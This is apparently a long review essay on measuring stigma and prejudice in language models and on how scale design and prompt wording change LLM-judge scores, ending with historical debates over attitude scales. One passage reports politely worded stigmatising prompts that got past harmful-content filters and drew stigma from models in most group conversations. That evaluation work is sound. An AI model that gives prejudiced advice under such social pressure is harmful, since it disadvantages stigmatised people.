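Gueorguieva and Caliskan also tested what the same models advise, using SocialStigmaQA, a published set of 10,360 prompts built from 37 everyday situations. In one, a family doctor asks whether to refuse a new patient, and in another, an employer asks whether to hire a candidate. Each situation appears with each of the 93 stigmas in three wordings. One is neutral, one has the user mention a good intention, and one has the user sound unsure. Each situation also appears once with no stigma. The model has to answer yes or no, and an answer key lists which answer is biased.

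The share of biased answers depended heavily on the type of stigma. Pachankis and colleagues had sorted the 93 stigmas into five clusters based on human ratings. The models gave biased answers 60% of the time for the "threatening" cluster, which contains stigmas that people see as dangerous, self-inflicted and easy to hide, such as a criminal record. The figure was 11% for the "sociodemographic" cluster, which includes old age and being Asian American.

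The more dangerous people considered a stigma, the larger the share of biased answers the models gave about it (r = 0.65). But the models' own danger ratings did not significantly predict the bias in an analysis that included all the human and model ratings. This may only mean that small models rate danger unreliably. Still, people's danger ratings were a better guide than the models' own ratings to which groups these models would advise against.

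The models' visibility ratings predicted biased advice (r = 0.55), which is puzzling because people consider the threatening stigmas easy to conceal. Reading the scale backwards would explain this too, because a model that did so would rate a criminal record as highly visible, and that is the kind of stigma that attracts biased advice.

The 60% figure mixes prejudice with caution that many people would defend, because the answer key treats all 93 stigmas alike. HIV and gang membership both rank high on danger, but only gang membership is evidence of how a person behaves. An employer might have good reason to hesitate to hire an active gang member, whereas turning away a patient with HIV is discrimination.

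### Questionnaires about illness

Studies of mental illness seem to disagree about how much stigma models express. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore and colleagues (2025) took short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary daily troubles from a long-running American survey of public attitudes. They asked models questions such as whether they would be willing to work closely with the person or live next door. For alcohol dependence, GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 43% of the time and Llama-3.1-405B 79% of the time. No model gave a stigmatising answer for daily troubles, and larger models were not clearly better.

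Xi Wang, Yujia Zhou and Guangyu Zhou of Peking University reached what looks like the opposite result in a study in *Nature Health*. Six large language models endorsed less stigma on standard stigma scales than a human benchmark based on 56,612 people, according to Bucci's (2026) Italian newspaper column on the study, *Lo stigma sociale di certe diagnosi e l'incognita IA*.

Both results can be true, because Moore and colleagues measured how often models' answers rejected someone, while the *Nature Health* study compared models with people, who also reject others. A model's answers could still be more tolerant than the public's even if 43% of them rejected an alcoholic as a neighbour. The two studies also differ in their models, questions and health conditions.

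The *Nature Health* study's later tests were more informative than its questionnaires. The researchers wrote 51 everyday situations, changed only the condition of the person involved, and collected 61,200 decisions from the models, or about 200 per model for each situation. Bucci reports that decisions about a person with a mental disorder, HIV or hepatitis B differed systematically from those about a healthy person. When the models completed short stories, they more often linked HIV and psychiatric conditions to danger or social distance. They tended to portray people with back pain or high blood pressure as pitiable or less competent.

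Neither a questionnaire about rejection nor a hostility score would detect that second pattern. Few people would refuse to live next door to someone with back pain, and pity isn't hostile. But a doctor who thinks a patient with back pain is less capable may explain less and make more decisions on the patient's behalf.

However, only the questionnaires in this study compare models with people. The stories compare a sick character with a healthy one, so they show that a diagnosis changes what models write, but not that models are more prejudiced than people would be in the same situations. Some of the changes could also be reasonable rather than stigmatising, such as offering to carry a heavy box for someone with back pain.

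### What the written reasoning adds

A model's reasoning can be stigmatising even when its answer is not. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) extended Moore and colleagues' test to four more conditions, including bipolar disorder and eating disorders, and had eight models explain their reasoning before answering. In one example, a model was willing to have a woman with depression marry into the family because depression is treatable. The multiple-choice score counts this answer as free of stigma, but the reasoning implies that a family could fairly turn away someone whose condition doesn't respond to treatment.

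Sankar and colleagues found substantially more stigma in the models' reasoning than in their final answers. This is partly to be expected, because an explanation of 30 to 50 words has more room for a questionable remark than a single letter does. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the eight models tested, labelled all the explanations. The researchers checked its labels on only 30 examples, though it did well on those. Sankar and colleagues all work for BetterHelp, an online therapy company with a commercial interest in how well chatbots handle mental illness.

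In the examples that clinicians reviewed, the models never expressed the belief that recovery is impossible or that mental illness is a moral failing. They did produce remarks about danger, incompetence and accepting people only if they get treatment. Developers may have trained the cruder beliefs out of the models, but Sankar and colleagues point out that their own questions may not have prompted them.

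The language of the questionnaire also affects the answers. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o gave more stigmatising answers in Chinese than in English on every measure of social stigma. The largest difference was on perceived stigma about depression, with averages of 2.73 in Chinese and 2.21 in English. On a measure of personal stigma towards mental illness, the averages were almost the same, at 4.44 and 4.39. The differences may partly reflect GPT-4o describing two societies rather than expressing two attitudes, but this can't explain all of them, because it also gave more stigmatising answers in Chinese about how dangerous particular people were and how much distance to keep from them.

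### Simulated women who have had an abortion

Models can also answer on behalf of stigmatised people, in which case the score represents a belief about how those people feel. *Can AI Understand What We Cannot Say?* (Sharma, Mampally and colleagues, 2025) used a 20-question scale that 627 American women who had had abortions answered in an earlier study. The scale covers isolation, self-judgement (guilt and shame), community condemnation and worries about other people's judgement.

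The researchers wrote 627 personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary respondents. The personas matched the original women in the proportions of each age group, race, religion, education level and reproductive history. Five models answered the whole scale three times as each persona.

The table shows how far each model's average was from the women's average, in standard deviations. A positive number means the model overestimated the stigma.

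| Model | Worries about judgement | Isolation | Self-judgement | Community condemnation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +1.18 | +0.96 | +0.11 | +0.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +1.14 | +0.89 | −0.68 | −0.93 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.61 | +0.72 | too high | +0.58 |
| Llama 70B | +0.36 | −0.04 | −0.96 | −0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.32 | +0.56 | −0.80 | −0.96 |

GPT-OSS has no figure for self-judgement because it gave all 627 personas the same score. The other gaps are measured in standard deviations, so they look larger when a model's answers barely vary and the standard deviation is small.

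Sharma and colleagues conclude that models overestimate the social side of stigma and underestimate the inner side. The overestimation is well supported, since all five models exaggerated worries about judgement and four exaggerated isolation. Only three of the five underestimated the inner side.

The models also got some group differences backwards. In the original study, Black women worried 0.40 points less about judgement than White women did, but four of the five models gave Black personas more worries than White ones. This is probably because the models associated lower status with feeling worse about everything. Sharma and colleagues mention research that attributes Black women's lower worry to defences they have built up against discrimination.

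One of the largest effects in the study is probably an artefact of the method. When a persona's time since the abortion was "Missing", all five models raised its isolation score, by 0.52 to 1.96 points. Survey researchers use this label for skipped questions, and real respondents never see it, but the models evidently treated it as a fact about the woman.

Another question was how often the woman had withheld information about her abortion from someone close to her. In the original study, 36% of the women answered "Never". No model gave this answer for any of the 627 personas, and the models rarely chose "Many times".

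The models seem completely unable to represent a woman who has nothing to hide, but the software settings may have contributed. For the stigma scale, the researchers ran four of the models at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how often the software picks an answer other than the most likely one. At 0.1, the software raises each answer's probability to the tenth power before rescaling. If a model gives "Never" a 25% chance and "More than once" a 50% chance, "Never" becomes 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024, times less likely than "More than once". If the secrecy question used the same setting, a model could assign "Never" a substantial probability and still almost never give that answer.

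The settings don't fully explain the absence of "Never" answers. GPT-5 mini ran at its default setting and didn't give that answer either. A model that understood the subject well should also rate "Never" as the most likely answer for at least some personas, and none did. A support service built on these models might therefore treat every user as if she were hiding her abortion, although more than a third of the women in the original study had never hidden theirs.

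### Attitudes to Dutch street language

Most of these studies did not give people and models the same direct and indirect tests. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) came closer to doing so. It examined attitudes to Straattaal ("street language"), a way of speaking Dutch that developed among young people in multi-ethnic cities. Straattaal borrows words, such as "doekoe" for money, from Sranan, Papiamento, English and the languages of Moroccan families.

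In the direct test, 83 Dutch people and seven models rated Straattaal and Standard Dutch separately on scales from 0 to 100. The researchers subtracted one rating from the other, so a positive difference means a stereotyped answer. People placed Straattaal 45 points closer to "with a migration background" than Standard Dutch. Five models gave similar differences, from 34 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 50 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Gemma 3 12B showed almost no difference, and Qwen3-30B placed Standard Dutch closer to "with a migration background" than Straattaal.

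When rating how good or bad the variety is, the models were milder than people, but by much less than their overall average suggests. People rated Straattaal 44 points more negatively than Standard Dutch, while the models averaged only about 10. That average includes prompts that told the models to answer as a speaker of Straattaal, and all seven models preferred Straattaal in that role. The reported differences between the instructions imply an average gap of roughly 25 points when the models were given no role and 36 when they were told to answer as a non-speaker.

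Six of the seven models linked Straattaal to a low social class more strongly than people did, with gaps of 40 to 52 points compared with 36 for people. These models readily describe the speakers as poor but less readily call their language bad, which is a judgement rather than a description and sounds more prejudiced.

People and models needed different indirect tests. People took an Implicit Association Test, in which they used two keys to sort words and names as fast as they could. They were much quicker when Straattaal words shared a key with names like Mohamed and Samira than when they shared one with Thomas and Laura, which suggests that people connect Straattaal with migrants. Reaction times would mean little for a language model, so the models instead assigned each word in a list to one of two names. A score of 1 means that every choice fits the stereotype, and 0 means no overall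 pattern. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 and Qwen3-30B scored 0.05.

People's results on the direct and indirect tests were only weakly correlated (ρ = 0.19), as is common in such research, while the models' results were more strongly correlated (ρ = 0.58). Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that people have separate automatic and deliberate responses, while a model draws on the same learned associations for both tests.

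The two correlations are not really comparable, though. The human correlation measures whether people who react strongly on one test also react strongly on the other. The model correlation is based on 21 points, from seven models under three instructions. Telling a model to answer as a speaker lowers its scores on both tests, which alone would produce a positive correlation. Including a model like Qwen would too, since it showed weak stereotypes on the word test and none of the usual ones on most of the ratings.

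Oldenhof and colleagues then gave 40 more people the same word test as the models. In 100 of 160 tests, the person assigned every word according to the stereotype, apparently because they had noticed what the test was about and applied a rule. The average score was 0.84, close to that of the best-known models, but it came from deliberate sorting rather than an automatic reaction. So although the word test is indirect, it does not measure anything unconscious, even in people.

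### Why direct and indirect answers differ

People often give the answer that makes them look good, which psychologists call socially desirable answering. Indirect tests are designed largely to avoid this. In an early indirect test of language models, from 2024, researchers asked models to describe the speaker of a text but did not mention race. The models chose more negative adjectives when the text was in African American English than when the same content was in Standard American English.

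Training on people's preferences can make a model behave as if it had a reputation to protect, because people are unlikely to prefer openly prejudiced responses. Bucci's explanation of the *Nature Health* results is that safety training can easily teach a model to avoid stigmatising phrases, but associations from the original training text remain and appear when the model completes a situation.

If this is right, models should do best on the prejudices that developers have worked on most. The 11% and 60% figures for the two clusters of stigmas seem to fit, and Gueorguieva and Caliskan suggest that work on legally protected groups may explain the low figure. But the sociodemographic stigmas are also those people consider harmless, so models that only reproduced public fears would show the same pattern. A better test would compare stigmas that people consider equally dangerous but that differ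 in legal protection.

*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models association tests across six categories related to medicine. All ten showed bias, and it was strongest for race (0.61) and socioeconomic status (0.56). Race is among the subjects that bias researchers have studied most, so training may have improved what models say about race without changing the associations much, as the explanation predicts. In the same study, stronger associations went with more discriminatory medical decisions.

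Safety filters also miss much of this bias. Gueorguieva and Caliskan ran the 10,360 advice prompts through separate models that developers use to catch harmful input. Meta's filter flagged only 44 of them as hate, and using it cut Llama's biased answers only from 33.5% to 32.1%. IBM's filter did more, reducing Granite's from 24.6% to 14.2%, but it rarely identified prejudice as the problem. Prejudice is hard for a filter to detect in a polite question about whether to refuse a patient, because the question contains no abusive words.

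Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SDARE-Bench* that fixed questionnaires become less informative as developers train models to suppress openly harmful answers. They wrote 1,138 single queries and 1,388 four-person conversations, most of them containing politely worded stigma that five harmful-content filters had let through. Each conversation ended with a request for advice or help with wording. Eight models expressed stigma much more often in the group conversations than in reply to single queries. When one speaker voiced the stigma and the other three joined in, the average rate reached 97.5%. The questionnaires in these studies don't test models under that kind of pressure.

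Some of the gap may exist because the tests measure different things, not because models conceal prejudice. That many Dutch people connect "doekoe" with migrants is a fact about the Netherlands, and a model that hadn't learned it would interpret Dutch less accurately. A person who knows a stereotype can disagree with a prejudiced item without being a hypocrite, and there is no reason to call the same pattern hypocrisy in a model. Stronger evidence of prejudice comes from decisions that are affected by a person's group but shouldn't be, such as refusing a patient.

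Training against explicit prejudice is currently the best explanation for why models do well on direct questions. If it is correct, safety training should sharply lower a model's stigma scores on questionnaires but change its results on indirect tests, such as story completions and word associations, much less. This could be tested directly. The size of any remaining prejudice is uncertain because the indirect tests seldom have a comparable human score.

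Fong and colleagues also asked their eight models to judge whether stigma was present in the same material. On average, the models were right about 74% of the group conversations and 69% of the single queries. They were slightly more accurate on the group conversations, where they also expressed more stigma. Similarly, the models in StereoTales wrote associations that they themselves rated as harmful. A model that scores other people's statements well may still give prejudiced advice, and unprejudiced answers to a questionnaire are not evidence that a model scores statements well.

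## Do the scale and the prompt change the score?

Studies that ask a model to score how hostile a statement is may use different scales, such as 1 to 5, 0 to 100 or −3 to +3. Researchers often convert the scores to a common range and compare them. The comparison is valid only if the converted scores depend on the statement and not on the scale.

### Sixteen scales for the same texts

Jo and colleagues tested that assumption in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*. Five models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash) scored 1,700 sentences from American news for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 reader comments from news sites for toxicity. Each model scored each text on 16 scales, which had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points. Half allowed only whole numbers, and the rest also allowed decimals. Half were signed, with negative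 numbers and 0 in the middle, and the rest were unsigned. For example, the signed 11-point scale ran from −5 to +5 and the unsigned one from 0 to 10.

The models were also tested with two prompts. The shorter one named the quality to be scored and explained the scale. The longer one added a detailed rubric, which for toxicity had the model score hate and harassment, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats separately before giving an overall score.

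The researchers converted every score to a range from 0 to 1:

z = (r − a) / (b − a)

Here r is the model's score, a is the lowest number on the scale and b is the highest. A 4 on the scale from 0 to 10 becomes 0.4, and so does a −1 on the scale from −5 to +5. If the numbering had no effect on the model's scoring, a text that got a 4 on the first scale would get a −1 on the second.

Jo and colleagues compared pairs of scales that differed in only one respect. Their first measure is how far a score moves, averaged over all the texts. If a comment gets a 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 (z = 0.25) and a 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 (z = 0.40), it has moved by 0.15. The second measure is the share of texts that change category when the range from 0 to 1 is cut into equal thirds. For toxicity, the thirds stand for "not toxic", "moderately toxic" and "extremely toxic". A comment that moves from 0.30 to 0.36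 changes category because it crosses the border at one third, while a larger move from 0.70 to 0.95 stays within the top third.

| What differed between the scales | Average move | Texts in a new category |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers or decimals | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Signed or unsigned | 0.085 | 20.3% |

A single change to the scale shifted scores by about a tenth of the scale's length and moved about one in five texts into a different category.

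Some of this is only rounding. On a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a model that can answer only 1, 2 or 3 has to score a text it would place at 0.2 as either 0 or 0.5. If scores were spread evenly, rounding them to three points would move them by 0.125 on average. Jo and colleagues measured a move of 0.146 between decimals and whole numbers on three-point scales. On 21-point scales, rounding would account for only about 0.013 of the measured 0.078. Chance also plays a part, because neither measure subtracts the differences that would appear if a model scored the same text twice on the same scale. The three open models ran at a temperature of 1, which leaves plenty of room for such differences.

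### Negative numbers and toxicity

Toxicity scores were by far the least stable. Between 29% and 40% of the comments changed category, depending on what differed between the scales, compared with 13% to 15% of the news sentences and 8% to 10% of the film reviews. Switching between signed and unsigned scales had the largest effect on toxicity scores. Among the scales that allowed decimals, the models put 47% to 52% of comments in the most toxic third when the scale was signed, but 12% to 22% when it was unsigned. Chance can't explain this gap, because it would affect both kinds of scale.

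The likely reason is that models read 0 as "no toxicity", although on the scale from −5 to +5 it means moderately toxic and "not toxic" belongs at −5. A 0 in the middle makes sense for political leaning, which has two opposite poles with a neutral point between them. Toxicity starts at none and goes up, and it has no clear opposite.

Suppose a model thinks a comment is 40% of the way from harmless to extremely toxic. It answers 4 on the scale from 0 to 10, which converts to 0.4, or moderately toxic. If it takes 0 as harmless on the signed scale, it answers +2, which converts to 0.7, or extremely toxic. In general, this misreading turns a toxicity of t into 0.5 + t/2, so every comment with a toxicity above one third lands in the top category, which should begin at two thirds.

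The same formula halves the differences between comments. If statements about one group average 0.2 and statements about another average 0.6, the misread scores are 0.6 and 0.8. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2, so a researcher would underestimate how much worse the second group is treated.

Jo and colleagues offer this explanation cautiously, because toxicity was the only quality with a single pole that they tested, and it also differs from the other two in other ways. They instructed the models in the prompt to give the lowest score to a comment with no toxicity. If the explanation is right, the models sometimes followed the familiar meaning of 0 instead of that instruction.

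We can't tell from the human labels that came with the comments which kind of scale is more accurate. Each label is the share of people who called the comment toxic, so a comment that everybody finds mildly toxic gets a 1. The fact that 43% of comments have labels in the top third therefore doesn't show that the signed scales are more accurate. The models' scores also ordered the comments quite differently from these labels, with a ρ between 0.24 and 0.38.

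People respond to negative numbers in a similar way. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment by Norbert Schwarz and others, in which respondents used a scale with the same words at each end, numbered either 0 to 10 or −5 to +5. Respondents chose the lower half less often when it had negative numbers, because they took the low end to mean the opposite of the quality rather than just its absence. A 2007 study by Roger Tourangeau and others found that numbering a seven-point scale from −3 to +3 instead of 1 to 7 also pushed answers upwards. The models may have learned this reading from human text. A researcher who compares a model's signed scores with a panel's unsigned ones will still find a difference in overall level that has nothing to do with how either rater views the comments.

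Hostility, harm and prejudice, like toxicity, have only one pole, so a scale with no negative numbers, whose lowest number means "none", suits them best. A scale from unfavourable to favourable, like the one Hinckley's students used for statements about Black Americans, has two poles and could reasonably have 0 in the middle.

### What makes scores more stable

The detailed rubric did not help. Compared with the short prompt, it changed the average shift in score by less than 0.01 and the share of texts that changed category by less than one percentage point. More reasoning helped slightly with switches between signed and unsigned scales. Raising the three open models from their lowest reasoning setting to their highest reduced the share of texts that changed category by 2.6 percentage points. It brought no clear improvement when the number of scale points changed, and Qwen's share rose from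 19.1% to 22.0%.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) got better results with long prompts. They had 15 people rate each of 521 sentences for toxicity from 1 to 7. Ten models then rated the same sentences on four scales (1 to 7, −3 to +3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100) with three prompts of different lengths, for a total of 120 combinations. After conversion to the panel's scale, the models' average scores were usually close to the panel's, with a typical gap of 0.16 points. On the −3 to +3 scale, however, the models rated toxicity an average of 0.31 points higher than the panel did. In the worst case, changing only the scale moved a model's average by 0.93 points.

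This confirms the direction of the effect but suggests that it is smaller. A model that always treated 0 as harmless would give every harmless sentence a 4 out of 7, three points too high. The average excess was 0.31, so these models mostly used the scale correctly. Several of them are more capable than the small, fast models that Jo and colleagues used, and none ran at its lowest reasoning setting for this task.

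The problem also shrank as the prompt got longer. Based on the averages Vaugrante and Hagendorff report, the typical gap on the signed scale was roughly 0.4 points with the shortest prompt and 0.15 with the longest.

The two findings about long prompts probably differ because the prompts contained different things. Jo and colleagues' rubric explained what toxicity consists of, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longest prompt explained what each number on the scale means and gave scored examples. A model that misunderstands the numbers needs the second kind of help. One of Jo and colleagues' results fits this explanation. Switching between signed and unsigned scales changed the category of 24.4% of texts when decimals were allowed, but only 16.3% on the whole-number scales, where the prompt described the intermediate levels in words.

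Kim and colleagues found something similar when GPT-5-mini graded answers on 13 numerical ranges. Compared with a scale from 0 to 5, other ranges moved 14.2% of the grades by more than 10 points out of 100. Moves of that size were more common on tasks that call for judgement (19.9%) than on tasks with checkable answers (11.8%). They were much more common on the unusual range from 6.2 to 7.2, where the model's grades clustered at 7.0. Telling the model that an excellent answer earns the maximum cut the share of grades that moved on this range from 64.8% to 3.2% for mathematics, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% for open-ended requests. Scoring hostility is more like grading open-ended requests, so a clear description of the top score is worth including but is unlikely to be enough.

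Ordinary unsigned scales are more interchangeable than these results might suggest. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models score ToxiGen, a large collection of machine-written statements for testing hate speech detectors, from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Agreement between the scales averaged about 0.95 on the intraclass correlation, which resembles an ordinary correlation but also falls when one set of scores is consistently higher. The correlation can easily be this high when some statements are harmless and others vile, even if many scores shift slightly. Those small shifts can still move a statement near a category border into a different category.

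Li and colleagues recommend a scale from 0 to 5. Across six tasks, models agreed most closely with twelve graduate students on that scale (0.853, against 0.805 for 0 to 10 and 0.840 for 0 to 100). For ToxiGen alone, the figures were 0.862, 0.832 and 0.834 respectively, but they come from only 25 statements, which is too few to choose between the scales for work on stigma.

### Rubric order, score labels and reference answers

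Even with the scale fixed, its presentation can change the scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a case in which a model was grading a financial advice assistant. Adding one example of an answer worth 4 points to the prompt shifted the scores of unrelated answers.

They then tested five judge models on answers to general requests, using a rubric that described each score from 1 to 5. They listed the descriptions from 5 down to 1 or in random order, and replaced the digits with letter grades or Roman numerals. The temperature was 0, so the software always chose the most likely answer, and few of the changes in score can be due to chance. The table shows the results for the strongest model and one of the weakest on 2,780 answers that people had also scored.

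| Rubric | GPT-4o: scores changed | GPT-4o: ρ with people | Qwen3-8B: scores changed | Qwen3-8B: ρ with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, digits | – | 0.57 | – | 0.51 |
| 5 to 1 | 24% | 0.58 | 46% | 0.52 |
| Random order | 23% | 0.59 | 35% | 0.48 |
| Letter grades | 18% | 0.56 | 31% | 0.48 |
| Roman numerals | 17% | 0.58 | 33% | 0.48 |

Listing the scores from 5 down to 1 changed almost half of Qwen's scores, but its ranking of the statements matched people's about as well as before. Most of the changed scores moved by one point, which suggests that those answers lay near the border between two scores. Averages over thousands of statements would hardly change. But if a moderator used a cut-off, the outcome for many borderline comments would depend on the prompt's layout.

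The study recommends unusual formats, such as descending order or letter grades, because they sometimes improved agreement with people. I don't think the evidence supports this as a general rule. The gains are mostly a few hundredths, and a format that improved agreement for one model often reduced it for another.

Adding a reference answer with a score had a much larger effect. A reference with the full 5 points changed 46% of GPT-4o's scores and generally improved agreement with people. When the reference had 1 to 4 points, several models tended to give similar scores to the answers they were grading.

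This advice applies less well to hostility, because a comment that earns a 5 shows a judge model only one extreme of the scale, whereas a full-mark answer shows it what a good answer looks like. A single mildly hostile example in the prompt could plausibly pull the scores of other comments towards its own score, although the study did not test this. Including examples from across the scale, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longer prompts do, seems safer.

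Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, examined why rubric order matters. A rubric with five descriptions is in effect a multiple-choice question, and models may favour an option because of its place in the list. To separate the effect of place from that of the score, they rotated the list so that each score appeared equally often in each place. A model with no preference for place would then pick each one 20% of the time. On summaries of news articles, Gemma-3-27B picked the last place 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first place more often than the last (28% against 17%), while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

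If a hostility rubric lists its scores in the usual order, from 1 to 5, these preferences would raise Gemma's scores and lower GPT-OSS-20B's. The two models would then seem to have different rater thresholds, partly because of the order of the list.

Changing the order of several questions in one prompt also shifted the scores in Xu and colleagues' tests, as reversing the ten hate speech questions did in Sachdeva and Boudol's. Correcting for the order of the answer options takes only a few runs. Averaging a model's scores over three random orders gave about two thirds of the improvement in agreement with people that ten orders gave, and five gave about 85%. Only the models with a strong preference for options in certain positions gained much.

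### Running the same prompt again

A model can also give a different score when given the same prompt again, because the software may draw the answer at random from the model's probabilities. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), three models each judged the same chat answers three times. Krippendorff's alpha between a model's runs was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Qwen 3, which had the highest alpha, gave the same judgement all three times in only 61% of cases. When the models rated summaries instead, Qwen and DeepSeek repeated their scores well for coherence but poorly for fluency, so consistency on one quality doesn't predict consistency on another.

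Other studies found that models repeated their scores almost perfectly. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used models to score how misaligned other models' answers were, and 94% of Claude Haiku 4.5's scores were identical across three runs at a temperature of 0. Temperature explains part of the difference. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier tests in which judge models repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0 but as little as 70% of the time at a temperature of 1.

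Setting the temperature to 0 makes the software report the model's most likely score on every run. This hides the model's uncertainty but does not reduce it.

A repeatable score can still be wrong, because repeated runs cannot reveal a bias that they all share. A model that answered 3 to every statement would be perfectly repeatable. More realistically, a model that reads 0 as "not toxic" on a signed scale can make the same mistake every time.

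Suppose a model scores a comment 0.8 points too high on average, and its runs vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.6. The typical error of one run is √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0. Averaging nine runs reduces the random part to 0.6/√9 = 0.2, but the typical error only falls to √(0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.82. More runs can't bring it below 0.8, because averaging doesn't remove the model's bias.

In Sunkavalli's study of essay scores, nine of the twelve models were consistent enough to reach a reliability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, but it moved the models' average strictness by no more than 9 points out of 1,000. Sunkavalli describes the scores as precise but wrong in a direction specific to each model.

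The other studies contain similar cases. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its own scores almost perfectly, but its alpha with a second judge model was only 0.63, so at least one of the two was repeating errors. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judge models, and two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a repeatability above 0.95 even though their choice between two answers depended heavily on which came first. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which has two small models score every response three times, therefore treats a model's agreement with itself and its agreement with people as separate results.

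A researcher with money for three runs will usually learn more by varying the prompt than by repeating it. Jo and colleagues recommend checking the main findings on at least one other scale. That could mean scoring the statements once from 1 to 5, once from 0 to 10 and once with the rubric in reverse order. If one group's statements are scored as more hostile than another's in all three runs, the finding does not depend on those choices. It could still reflect a bias that occurs with every version of the prompt, which researchers can detect only by comparing the scores with people's ratings.

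## Which people do the scores resemble?

Any comparison between a model and a human panel depends on who was on the panel. The StereoTales panel lived in the UK, and most of the people who rated the Measuring Hate Speech corpus were White Americans. If other people would have given different scores, a model that matches one of these panels resembles that panel rather than people in general. Psychologists began arguing about this problem almost a century ago, over the statements about Black Americans that Hinckley used.

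### Three groups of judges

Hinckley tested whether judges' own opinions affect where they place a statement, because a scale is useless if its values depend on who the judges are. The study included 600 white and 250 Black students from nine colleges and schools. Before sorting the statements, the students read six short opinions and marked the ones closest to their own. Hinckley used these marks to form a hostile and a friendly group of white students, and left out the neutral ones. The Black students formed a third group.

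The scale values from the hostile white students correlated at .98 with those from the friendly white students and at .935 with those from the Black students. Hinckley chose 32 statements for the finished scale, and the friendly students put them in the same order as the hostile ones, with one exception. Hinckley concluded that a carefully built scale does not depend on its judges' attitudes. In *Commentary on Rice's "Statistical Studies of Social Attitudes and Public Opinion"*, Thurstone, who had invented the method, likewise called scales built from three groups' sortings "practically identical".

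Even a correlation of .935 leaves room for the two groups to disagree about individual statements. If the statements were spread evenly over the eleven piles, their standard deviation would be about 3 piles, and a typical statement would lie about 3 × √(1 − 0.935²), or roughly one pile, from the position predicted from the other group's sorting.

A high correlation can also hide a large shift in one part of the scale. Suppose one group places eleven statements in piles 1 to 11, one in each. If a second group agrees about eight of them but puts the middle three two piles lower, the correlation between the two groups is still .96.

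### The judges who were left out

Hinckley excluded every student who had put 30 or more of the 114 statements in one pile. The statements covered the scale fairly evenly, so putting more than a quarter of them in one pile looked like carelessness. Hinckley mentions that this bunching was especially noticeable among the Black students.

In 1952, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Muzafer Sherif objected that the rule had removed many of the judges who cared most about the issue. They expected these judges to bunch statements, because people with strong views accept few positions as close to their own and lump the rest together as objectionable.

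Sherif, in *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes*, summarises experiments he ran with Hovland. They gave Hinckley's 114 statements to 300 students, about a third of them Black. The students sorted the statements twice, about two weeks apart, once into eleven piles and once into as many piles as they liked. Students with strong views put disproportionately many statements at the end of the scale opposite their own position, while moderate students spread the statements more evenly.

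According to Sherif, carelessness is "extremely unlikely" to explain this. The students who bunched their statements when they had eleven piles were the ones who used only three or four when they could choose the number. A lazy student would also prefer a few big piles, but laziness would not make people choose the end opposite to their own opinion.

Hinckley's own account supports the objection on the main point. The rule removed people who bunched statements, and bunching was most common in the group with the most at stake. Hinckley does not report how many judges the rule removed, so we can't tell how far .935 would have fallen had they been kept. Researchers who drop "inconsistent" or "too uniform" annotators today, as Kennedy and colleagues did when they built the hate speech scale, also risk removing a point of view along with the careless work.

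### Why the middle moves most

The students in these experiments disagreed most about statements near the middle of the scale. In *Reference scale and placement of items with the own categories procedure* (1968), LaFave and Sherif had 317 students sort 25 descriptions of people, from very integrationist to very segregationist. One described somebody who would stop Black people from voting, which clearly belongs at the segregationist end. Another described a man who will eat in the same restaurant as Black customers as long as they don't sit at his table. A white student in the segregated South might have called him a moderate, while a Black student barred from most restaurants could easily have considered him a segregationist.

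The wording of an extreme statement is enough to place it on the scale, but readers have to apply their own standard to place a middling one. Middling statements also have more room to vary, because they can move in either direction, while a statement in the last pile can move in only one.

LaFave and Sherif compared 95 students at a Black university, 78 members of a fraternity known for its southern traditions, and 144 white students from ordinary classes. Only 7% of the Black students used five or more piles, compared with 23% of the fraternity members and 36% of the other white students. The fraternity members were committed to the opposite side from the Black students, yet they also used fewer piles than the other white students. This weakens the rival explanation that Black students used fewer piles because segregated schools had given them a worse education.

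Because the students used different numbers of piles, LaFave and Sherif converted each placement to a common scale:

v = 100p / (k + 1)

Here p is the pile's number and k is the number of piles the student used. The second of five piles becomes 200/6, or 33. The formula can give different scores to students who both chose their most extreme pile, since the first of three piles becomes 25 and the first of eight becomes 11. This flaw adds disagreement at the ends of the scale, but LaFave and Sherif still found more in the middle, where all but one statement had a wider spread of placements than the statements towards the ends.

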